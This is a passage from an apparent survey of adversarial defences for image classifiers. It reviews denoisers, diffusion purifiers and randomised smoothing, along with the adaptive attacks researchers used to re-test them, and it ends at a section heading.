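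Pixel deflection, the other defence they tested, was designed to prevent this kind of attack. Attackers can follow the gradient through a smooth front end, so Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, chose one without a usable gradient. It replaces 100 randomly chosen pixels, each with a random neighbour, mostly in parts of the picture that matter little to the classifier, and then removes noise by shrinking the picture's wavelet coefficients towards zero.

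They tested the front end on ImageNet pictures that the classifier labelled correctly without an attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 4.8%. The front end raised it to 92.7%, or to 98.0% with a majority vote over ten runs. Against an iterated version of the one-step attack, replacing only about 0.1% of the pixels, without the wavelet step, raised accuracy from 14.1% to 82.4% with the vote. The perturbations must have depended on very exact relations between pixels.

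None of these attacks took pixel deflection into account. Prakash and colleagues also left out PGD, because they thought it did not work well on large images. Athalye and Carlini used PGD, with BPDA for the pixel replacement, and reduced accuracy to 0% with a perturbation budget of 4/255. To allow for the randomness, they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the system gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten. Their targeted attack met this standard on 97% of images.

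### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (2019) presents a related front end that drops a large share of the pixels at random and fills the gaps by matrix estimation. Matrix estimation treats the picture as a table of numbers and looks for a simple table that fits the remaining entries. The rows of a photograph tend to resemble one another, so a simple table should capture the main content but lose the fine structure of a perturbation. The classifier is trained on many such reconstructions.

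Unlike most of the other defences here, ME-Net had already been tested against adaptive attacks by its developers. Their main attack used PGD with BPDA, computing gradients as if the whole front end left the image unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and got similar results, with 35% accuracy for the normally trained version and 50% for the adversarially trained one.

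The attack had accounted for the missing gradient but not for the randomness. It restarted from several random points, but each step used the gradient from only one random set of dropped pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 13% on another version of the defence, which used a slower matrix estimation method.

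They then looked for the source of the remaining 15%. The main matrix estimation method barely filled in the missing pixels in these small pictures. They also attacked the classifier without the front end and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. The remaining robustness therefore seems to come mostly from training the classifier on damaged pictures, which made it slightly more robust, and little from cleaning the attacked picture.

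### A denoiser and a classifier make a new classifier

If g is the denoiser and f the classifier, the combined system f(g(x)) is itself a classifier, with its own gradient and its own mistakes. An attacker computes that gradient by passing the gradient of f back through g. This removes the directions that the denoiser erases, so the attack builds its perturbation from the directions that the denoiser preserves or amplifies.

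Meng and Chen made this point themselves, describing MagNet and its classifier as "a new composite classifier" and arguing that adversarial images must exist for any such system that falls short of human judgement. Their argument doesn't cover how close those images are to ordinary pictures, which matters because a denoiser that forced the attacker to make large, visible changes would still be useful. Re-tests of three defences measured this distance. In the table, the figures for the sparse Fourier transform are median numbers of changed pixels, and the others are average l2 lengths. APE-GAN is a front end like MagNet's reformer, but its developers trained it on one-step adversarial images, with a second network that checked whether its output looked clean.

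| Defence | Pictures | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Sparse Fourier transform | MNIST | 15 pixels | 14.8 pixels |

MagNet and APE-GAN increased the change an attacker had to make to an image by 6% to 67%. These figures are upper limits, and Carlini and Wagner say they did not tune their attack on MagNet. They add that adversarial training increases the required change by much more.

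They also examined how the attack got past APE-GAN. By their measure, the attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the cleaned versions were 5.8 away. APE-GAN had enlarged the perturbation it was meant to remove, and faint lines in the attacked digits became darker after cleaning.

These denoisers were not trained on perturbations designed to get through them, so their training gives no reason to expect better results. MagNet's autoencoders learned from clean pictures, and the guided denoiser learned from 210,000 adversarial images that its designers had made in advance to fool classifiers without a denoiser.

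### Training the denoiser against adaptive attacks

The natural reply is to include those perturbations in the training. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, kept a normally trained classifier f fixed and adjusted only the weights of an autoencoder g in front of it. The objective was to minimise the average of

max L(f(g(x + δ)), y) + λD(g(x), x),

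where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The first term is the usual loss of adversarial training, with PGD run through the autoencoder and the classifier together at every training step. The second penalises the autoencoder for altering clean pictures, and λ sets its weight.

Li and colleagues compared the autoencoder with the guided denoiser and with ordinary adversarial training of the classifier. These are their CIFAR-10 results for attacks on the complete system.

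| Defence | No attack | One-step attack, 8/255 | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 22.6% | 10.4% |
| Guided denoiser | 83.3% | 18.1% | 9.7% |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 63.5% | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 71.1% | 52.1% | 48.2% |

The guided denoiser did no better than no defence, which agrees with Athalye and Carlini's result. Training a similar denoiser, an autoencoder, against adaptive attacks raised accuracy under PGD by about 34 points. But adversarial training alone did slightly better under attack and much better on clean images, so it can account for the whole gain. The order was the same on MNIST, where accuracy under attack was 1.3% for the guided denoiser, 94.8% for the autoencoder and 97.2% for the adversarially trained classifier.

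We should expect this result if the denoiser and classifier form one network, because training the autoencoder adversarially then amounts to adversarial training of that network with its later layers frozen. The absolute figures are probably too high, since ten steps of PGD is a short attack. Li and colleagues also report that the autoencoder kept 82.7% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack has no perturbation budget, so the high accuracy probably means its search failed.

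The autoencoder does have the practical advantage that it can be moved to another classifier. When Li and colleagues placed the MNIST autoencoder in front of three other convolutional networks, accuracy under white-box PGD was between 88.2% and 90.9%. With a network of a different type, it was 71.8%. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once, none of them this network, raised its accuracy to 85.4%.

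Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, report a larger benefit from much the same idea. On CIFAR-10, their autoencoder beat adversarial training of the classifier by an average of 8.20% on clean pictures and 6.17% on attacked ones. The gain may come from the autoencoder's many extra layers and weights rather than from denoising, since a larger network may benefit more from adversarial training even if the added layers don't clean the picture. A fair comparison would give the adversarially trained classifier the same extra capacity.

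On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, their autoencoder also improved the robustness of classifiers it had not been trained with, but it did not do so on CIFAR-10. They argue that the robustness was real because the system also handled naturally corrupted pictures better than adversarially trained classifiers did. This is weak evidence, since LCANets also did well on corrupted pictures but still failed under PGD.

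Feature denoising, by Xie and colleagues (2019), puts denoising steps between the layers of the classifier and trains the whole network adversarially. Li and colleagues point out that this ties the denoiser to one model, so it is no longer portable. As with the autoencoders, the robustness could come from the denoising, the adversarial training or both. Showing that the denoising steps contribute requires a comparison with a network that had the same adversarial training but no denoising steps.

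### Defences that made adversarial training worse

That comparison was negative for several other defences. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attacks with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Thermometer encoding is the front end that recodes each pixel value as a row of binary values.

| Added defence | Adversarial training alone | Combined, original attack | Combined, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
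| k-winners-take-all | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| Thermometer encoding | 47% | 80% | 30% |
| ME-Net | Over 40% | 50% | 32% |

In each case, the added defence combined with adversarial training looked more robust than adversarial training alone, until other researchers used a stronger attack and found it was less robust. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the perturbations found by the attack used in training. If the added defence hides the gradient, that attack finds mostly harmless perturbations, and the network doesn't learn to resist the harmful ones.

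The developers' own tests of thermometer encoding had suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. Accuracy was 80% under that attack but fell to 67% on adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. The developers had used the same kind of white-box attack in training, so training missed the same kinds of adversarial images as the test.

Li and colleagues' autoencoder avoids this problem because PGD can follow its gradient. PGD can also follow the gradient of an LCA layer, which may be why Teti and colleagues found that adding one improved adversarial training. With k-winners-take-all, the defender would have to train against the stronger attack. That attack evaluates the network at 20,000 points in each of 100 steps, so every round of training would take two million evaluations per picture, 200,000 times as many as ten-step PGD.

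## Diffusion models as denoisers and the cost of attacking them fully

Most of the front ends that failed in these re-tests cleaned an image in one or a few passes. A diffusion model takes dozens or hundreds of steps and adds random noise along the way. This makes it a better denoiser, but attacking the complete system then takes a lot of computation, so early tests used attacks that only approximated the system's gradient.

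### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network D that learns the task of a denoising autoencoder at many noise levels. Given a noisy picture x and its noise level σ, it returns a guess D(x; σ) at the clean picture. Purification then has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input.
2. Remove the noise gradually. Each step lowers the noise level from σ to a slightly smaller σ′ and moves the picture part of the way towards the network's current guess: x ← x + ((σ − σ′)/σ)(D(x; σ) − x). Going from σ = 1 to σ = 0.9, for example, moves it a tenth of the way. Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step.
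3. Give the result to the classifier.

The added noise is meant to hide the perturbation. For example, a CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has length 1.74. Adding noise with standard deviation σ turns the clean and attacked pictures into two distributions of noisy pictures, whose centres are 1.74/σ standard deviations apart. With σ = 0.25 the distance is 7 standard deviations, so a denoiser could in principle restore the perturbation along with the picture. With σ = 2 the distance is 0.87 standard deviations, and the distributions largely overlap.

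Noise hides the picture's content in the same way as it hides the perturbation. Two pictures that differ by 0.25 in every value are 13.9 apart, or 7 standard deviations of the noise at σ = 2, but a detail that separates two similar classes may be no larger than the perturbation. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a photograph of a panda. A standard diffusion model began to lose fine details, such as a stick of bamboo, at σ = 4, and the panda was no longer recognisable at σ = 16.

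They also illustrate the problem with two classes of numbers, one centred on +1 and the other on −1. If the noise pushes an input below zero, the reverse steps take it to −1, whichever class it came from. For an input at exactly +1, this happens 2% of the time with σ = 0.5, 16% with σ = 1 and 31% with σ = 2. The defender has to choose a noise level that hides most perturbations without causing too many of these errors.

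### Energy-based and score-based forerunners

Earlier purifiers also moved a picture towards more probable ones in many noisy steps. In the energy-based defence of Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, called *Stochastic Security*, a deep network assigns each picture an energy U(x), which is low for likely pictures. The defence then repeats the update

x ← x − (η²/2)∇U(x) + ηz

The method updates the image 1,500 times, each time taking a step downhill in energy, as a Hopfield network does, and adding fresh Gaussian noise.

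Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) instead trained a network to estimate the score, the direction in which a picture's probability rises fastest. A denoiser D gives the same information, because the score at noise level σ is approximately (D(x; σ) − x)/σ². On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, BPDA left the energy-based defence with 54.90% accuracy and the score-based one with 66.91%. PGD with EOT later reduced the score-based defence's accuracy to 33.48%.

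### DiffPure and its first re-test

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, in 2022. They proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases, although this does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same budget, and 40.93% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

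They computed the attack's gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards along the path of the picture instead of storing the path. This takes little memory but gives only an approximate gradient.

Lee and Kim (2023) ran the full defence but computed the gradient from a surrogate, the same diffusion model taking fewer, longer steps. The surrogate was short enough to backpropagate through in full. Using PGD and EOT, they reduced DiffPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 46.84%. Its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, at 38.71%.

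Lee and Kim also proposed a defence that runs the diffusion model eight times. Its accuracy was 55.82% on CIFAR-10 and 42.15% on ImageNet. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, object that they tested this defence only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure, and did not design a new attack for it.

### Computing the exact gradient

To compute a gradient through a chain of steps, software normally stores all of the network's intermediate results at every step. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that the memory needed for an energy-based purifier grew in proportion to the number of steps. A graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory could not go beyond 150 steps, a tenth of the number the defence uses.

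MEFA avoids this with gradient checkpointing, an established technique for saving memory. During the forward run it stores only the picture at each step and the noise used there. For a CIFAR-10 picture, these take about 25 kilobytes per step, or 37 megabytes for 1,500 steps. The attack then works backwards from the last step, rerunning each step from its stored picture, computing its gradient and discarding the internal results. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the gradients of the steps, as in an unrolled attractor network.

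This gives the exact gradient for that run, and the processor needs memory for only one step at a time. The rerun must use the stored noise, because a fresh draw would give the gradient of a different path. Recomputing every step roughly doubles the time. One experiment on DiffPure with 510 pictures took nine days.

Other groups have worked on better gradients for attacking diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues cite *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) among attacks that improve optimisation or save memory by methods such as checkpointing.

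### One lucky purification

Even with exact gradients, testers have to decide when a random defence counts as correct. Suppose 60% of the purifications of one attacked picture lead to the right label. A test with a single purification counts the picture as robust 60% of the time, and a majority vote over 51 purifications is right about 93% of the time. But if the attacker may submit the picture five times, with one purification each time, the system gets all five right only 8% of the time.

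Some tests have instead exaggerated the attack's success by checking the label after every step and stopping at the first mistake. A system that labels a picture correctly 95% of the time has a 99.4% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 checks, even if the attack does nothing.

MEFA therefore saves the attacked picture and tests it separately, averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification each, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50. The separate test also changed the result for an earlier attack. DiffAttack reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues ran the attack and re-tested the saved pictures with 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

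### What exact gradients found

The main CIFAR-10 results are for 510 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Both attacks used expectation over transformation (EOT) with 20 random draws per step. The second defence is an older type of diffusion purifier that uses discrete steps.

| Defence | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete-step diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
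| Energy-based, smooth version | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

BPDA had defeated pixel deflection, but it lowered DiffPure's accuracy only slightly. It treats a hundred denoising steps as though they left the picture unchanged, which evidently gives a poor gradient. The adjoint method was even less effective: when Du and colleagues used it in a PGD attack on 100 pictures, DiffPure kept 91.67% accuracy, and each picture took longer than with the exact gradient. Lee and Kim's surrogate took about four minutes per picture instead of 18 and reduced accuracy to 50.59%, so it is a reasonable choice for a tester with less computing power.

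DiffPure's 2022 figure of 70.64% has therefore fallen to about 42%. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar figure, 42.20%, for DiffPure with a larger classifier under PGD with exact gradients. Both figures are still upper bounds, but they are much better than the 0% for the guided denoiser and pixel deflection. DiffPure also did well against l2 attacks, with 77.65% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, even though it had not been trained for either norm.

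On ImageNet, attacks using the exact gradient reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% in the original tests. These results come from only 100 images, so each could easily be off by several points.

The energy-based result is for a retrained version of the defence, not the original. The original network used leaky ReLUs, which make the energy piecewise linear. Its gradient ∇U is then constant within each piece, so the derivative of a purification step is the identity, and the "exact" gradient is the same as BPDA's. As in the rounding example, the gradient contains no information about the jumps between pieces. Du and colleagues, including Hill, who helped design the original defence, retrained the network with a smooth activation function to get a useful gradient. The 6.08% shows that this kind of purification can fail almost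 completely, but the original network may be more or less robust. Its accuracy was still 53.5% under BPDA, and Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work.

They also varied the diffusion model's training pictures. A discrete-step model trained on photographs of food kept 82.75% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures but only 7.65% under the exact attack. Training on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures gave 37.89%, slightly better than the 35.48% with CIFAR-10 alone. The protection therefore depends on how well the model has learned the kind of picture it has to clean. This fits the idea that a denoiser works by returning pictures to a thin region of natural ones.

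### An approximate attack that failed

Räber and colleagues tried both an approximate and an exact attack on Lee and Kim's purifier, using ImageNet pictures. For the approximate attack, they trained another network to imitate the purifier and took gradients from the imitation, as in BPDA. With a budget of 8/255, the system labelled 69% of 100 attacked pictures correctly, compared with 68% without an attack. Raising the budget to 64/255 reduced accuracy to 12%, but random noise of that size alone reduced it to 27%. They suspect that the imitation could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from one run to the next. The experiment took about 2,000 hours of processor time.

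For the exact attack, they shortened the purifier to nine diffusion steps so they could compute the gradient through all of them. They began with 64 correctly labelled pictures and ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT at a budget of 8/255, checking the labels after every step. Nine of the 64 pictures (14.1%) were never mislabelled, but a single unlucky purification was enough to count as a failure. The average accuracy over the second half of the attack, 28.1%, better measures how often the system was right. They put its overall accuracy at 19.9% after allowing for the pictures it already got wrong without an attack.

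The exact attack targeted the nine-step purifier, which is weaker than the full one, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the gradients. But anyone who ran only the approximate attack would have concluded that it did no harm.

### Compression as a cheaper purifier

Lee and Kim's purifier took more than an hour to process 100 pictures, so Räber and colleagues mostly used learned image compression, which can process the same number in 1.5 seconds. A compressor encodes a picture in a small amount of data and rebuilds it. Some compressors also learn to fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so the result looks like a real photograph. Räber and colleagues call this "realism" and argue that it makes a front end harder to attack.

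Their best evidence comes from a compressor called CRDR, whose realism they could adjust. With a budget of 4/255 and 400 steps of PGD, accuracy on ImageNet was 19.22% at high realism and 7.68% at low realism. The high-realism version was also more accurate without an attack, at 62.02% compared with 46.14%, but it kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack too, 31% compared with 17%. Doubling the steps from 200 to 400 changed each result by less than one percentage point. A ten-step attack, which they used for most of their tests, left the high-realism version with 36.10% accuracy.

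In two other cases, the exact gradient made the defence look stronger than it was. A compressor called Hyperprior kept 78.72% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 8/255, but only 0.02% when the gradient came from an imitation network. Räber and some of the same colleagues had earlier claimed that applying JPEG compression 50 times in a row gave extra robustness. Accuracy with this defence was 67.92% when the attack computed the gradient through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it computed the gradient through only one. A tester should therefore try both exact and approximate gradients on a front end with many steps.

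They also placed CRDR in front of eleven of the leading robust classifiers from RobustBench. It lowered accuracy under attack for all eleven, so realistic compression seems to offer little to a classifier that is already robust.

### NADD and AMRM-Pure

Two defences from 2026 reportedly beat both DiffPure and adversarial training. Their figures come from their developers' own tests on 512 images, with gradients computed through the whole purifier. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and the same type of classifier. The figures for DiffPure and adversarial training come from earlier work, as quoted by Nguyen and colleagues.

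| Defence | No attack | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.06% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% | 75.83% |
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |

AutoAttack is the weaker of the two attacks on all three purifiers, and Dou and colleagues themselves cite studies which found that it overestimates the robustness of diffusion models. Both new defences lead adversarial training by a wide margin under AutoAttack, and their developers base the comparison on that lead. The comparison should instead use the lower figures, on which both defences fall behind adversarial training (59.52% for NADD and 62.13% for AMRM-Pure, against 63.38%).

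The same problem affects NADD's ImageNet result. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. They list the previous best purifier, by Lee and Kim, at 42.15% under AutoAttack, but Räber and colleagues attribute that figure to PGD with EOT, so the two defences may have faced different attacks. The record also depends on which classifiers are included. Räber and colleagues tested eleven robust classifiers without a purifier, and all kept at least 58% under ten steps of PGD with this budget, although most of them are larger networks and ten steps is a short attack.

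NADD stands for noise-amplified diffusion defence. On CIFAR-10 it starts from very strong noise, σ = 16, and keeps the picture's content by pulling the result back towards the input x₀ at each reverse step:

x ← (1 − w)(result of the ordinary step) + w(x₀ + u).

The offset u has a random direction and a length between 0.75 and 1, so the target is close to the input but not identical to it. The pull stops at a noise level of 0.585, and the ordinary steps complete the process.

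By the published formula, w is roughly 0.9, so each step replaces about nine-tenths of the picture with the input, including its perturbation. Hardly any of the strong noise can survive more than a few such steps, so the last stage must do most of the cleaning. One of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments supports this, because robust accuracy fell almost to zero when they kept pulling the picture toward the input until the end. They also found that stronger starting noise improved robustness, which the formula does not obviously explain. An attack designed around the last stage would be a natural next test, and they leave attacks tailored to NADD's correction step to future work.

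NADD's speed gain is easier to accept. It cleans an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds, compared with 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-run defence. Because NADD uses few steps, exact gradients also take less computation.

AMRM-Pure uses a network that reconstructs hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones. Dou and colleagues found that even small perturbations change which patches the network relies on and make its reconstructions worse. Their defence therefore alters the picture to reduce the reconstruction error, using PGD for the defender's benefit:

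x ← x − λ · sign(∇L_rec(x)),

where L_rec is the reconstruction error and λ the step size. The strongest version uses a masked diffusion model for the reconstruction. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy under PGD with EOT was 50.57%, compared with 42.99% for the same model used as an ordinary diffusion purifier. Fine-tuning on adversarial images made against the complete system raised it to 62.13%, so much of the final result comes from a form of adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the fine-tuned version reached 36.87%.

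The sign function makes these figures hard to interpret. As with the leaky ReLUs, the exact derivative of each purification step is the identity, so a literal exact-gradient attack would be the same as BPDA with the identity function. BPDA left 85.41% accuracy and the exact-gradient attack left 62.13%, so the two attacks probably treated this step differently. An attacker could replace the sign function with a smooth approximation, as in the attack on the sign-only front end, but the result may depend heavily on the approximation chosen.

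Dou and colleagues also designed an attack tailored to their own defence, searching for images that are both misclassified and easy to reconstruct. It was less effective than their standard attack at every setting they tried. They conclude that the two aims conflict, but a specialised attack that does worse than a general one adds no evidence of robustness.

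## Denoising with a certified radius

DiffPure kept 41.76% accuracy under the exact-gradient attack, but a better attack could lower that figure again. A provable guarantee is possible if the system classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes a vote, instead of cleaning the picture once and accepting the resulting label. The size of the majority gives a distance within which no attack can change the result.

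### Voting over noisy copies

This method is called randomised smoothing, and most later work uses the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a picture x, and returns the label that f gives most often over all possible draws of the noise. Suppose f gives the label A to at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Then g also returns A for every picture whose l2 distance from x is less than

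R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.32.

The proof looks for the classifier that would be worst for the defender. An attacker who adds δ to the picture moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. Of all the classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud A, the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so after the move the share of votes for A is

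Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 moves the cloud by 0.8 standard deviations, and A still gets at least 68% of the votes. At a length of 0.32, the worst case is an even split. Any real classifier does at least as well as the worst case, so A keeps its majority under every perturbation shorter than 0.32.

If the second most common label has a share of at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This equals σΦ⁻¹(p) if q = 1 − p, and is larger if the remaining votes are split among several labels.

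### Why an adaptive attack cannot break it

The theorem applies to any classifier f, whatever its network size or front end. Its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows all the weights and has unlimited computing power, because the proof covers the worst classifier and the worst direction of perturbation.

The classifier f itself may still be just as easy to fool. If the pictures it mislabels near x lie in small, scattered regions, an attacker can find one, but few noisy copies of the attacked picture will fall in those regions, so the majority vote doesn't change. If the mislabelled pictures fill a large region close to x, many noisy copies of the clean picture will fall there too, which reduces the majority and therefore the certified radius.

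Ordinary purification doesn't count the labels from many random runs, so it has no majority from which to compute a certified radius. DiffPure, for example, also adds noise, but it labels a picture after one run.

The vote needs fresh noise that the attacker can't predict. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could search for an image that the vote would get wrong with that noise.

Small changes to the vote can also invalidate the formula. *AuditVotes*, a later defence, discards some of the noisy copies and counts votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that the AuditVotes theorem uses each label's share of the retained copies, but the proof concerns each label's retained votes as a share of all the copies. Suppose a system with σ = 0.25 keeps 60% of the copies, and 90% of those vote for A. The theorem gives a radius of 0.32. But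 A has only 54% of all the copies and the other labels have 6%, which supports a radius of about 0.21.

### Estimating the majority

Nobody can compute the exact vote of a neural network over all possible noise, so the defender must estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They replaced the observed share with a lower bound that has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A bound of 0.9 requires about 90.3% of the 100,000 copies to agree. If the bound is not above one half, the system abstains.

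Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ. A larger σ raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

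### Adding a denoiser

A classifier trained only on clean pictures does badly on noisy copies, so its majorities are small or wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left an existing classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The system adds noise, denoises the picture, classifies the result and repeats this to collect votes. The denoiser and classifier together count as f, so the same theorem applies.

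Salman and colleagues say that the denoiser only has to deal with the Gaussian noise that the defender added. It is trained on exactly that kind of noise. It no longer has to remove the attacker's perturbation, and the certificate still holds if it restores that perturbation along with the picture.

At a radius of 0.5, a standard ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one. Training that denoiser required the classifier's gradients. A denoiser trained on substitute classifiers instead reached 31%, so the method also works for a commercial service whose weights are secret.

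On CIFAR-10, the best denoisers learned to preserve the classifier's label instead of the exact pixel values. Liao and colleagues had trained their guided denoiser with a similar aim, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The objective was useful in both cases, but only the later system took a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, which is the basis for its certified radius.

### An off-the-shelf diffusion model

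Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a published diffusion model. Many diffusion models shrink the picture as they add noise, producing √α · x plus noise with variance 1 − α, where α falls from one step to the next. To use such a model, the defender finds the step at which

σ² = (1 − α)/α,

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale, multiplies the noisy picture by √α, and asks the model for its estimate of the clean picture.

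They used this first estimate and skipped the gradual removal of noise that DiffPure relies on. Gradual removal usually adds fresh noise at each step, which destroys information about the original. The resulting pictures are sharper, but some of the detail is invented and may belong to another class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also attributes greater variance to extra denoising steps. Extra steps can still help if they add no fresh noise. A sampler that works this way raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1, although it ran the diffusion model 35 times per picture instead of once.

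Part of the improvement over earlier denoisers came from training on many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

The ImageNet results show what the choice of σ does. The column for radius 0 gives accuracy without an attack.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
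| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros follow from the sampling limit, since with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25 no picture can have a certified radius above 0.80. The classifier on its own was 88.6% accurate, so the strongest noise lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by more than 28 points. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports a loss on another task, outlining objects in pictures, where diffusion denoising at a high noise level reduced a score from 79.3 to 61.3, while a low noise level hardly changed it.

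### The best results so far

Researchers usually report the best σ for each radius, so a row in the next table may combine results from several systems. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on denoised images for the CIFAR-10 results shown here. The last two rows are from 2025.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
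| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 43% | 22% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | – | 41% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 61.4% | 39.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report the highest ImageNet figures. When a denoiser misestimates the noise, its output differs from the pictures the classifier was trained on. They therefore used a form of adversarial training, in which they searched for noise that maximised the classifier's error after denoising and fine-tuned the classifier on the results. However, they tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, and the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was six pictures at a radius of 0.5 and one at 2.0. On 500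 CIFAR-10 pictures, the gain at a radius of 1.0 was 3.8 percentage points.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to give similar internal descriptions to versions of a picture at neighbouring noise levels, and then to label noisy pictures without restoring them first. The table understates this method because the base classifiers differ. When they ran the diffusion method with a classifier about the size of their smaller network, its ImageNet accuracy was 61.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 21.2% at 2.0. Their smaller network reached 62.6% and 27.0% with the same number of noisy copies.

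A defender who wants both small and large radii from a single system can let σ depend on the picture. In general this breaks the proof, because an attacker could change σ by changing the picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with two votes. The first chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice can't change, and the second chooses the label. The guarantee covers the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, the system reached 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at radii of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. In the same study, the diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 64.4%, 52.4%, 34.8% and 0%. The adjustable version therefore scores a few points lower at the three smaller radii but can certify some pictures at 2.0.

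### The cost of the vote

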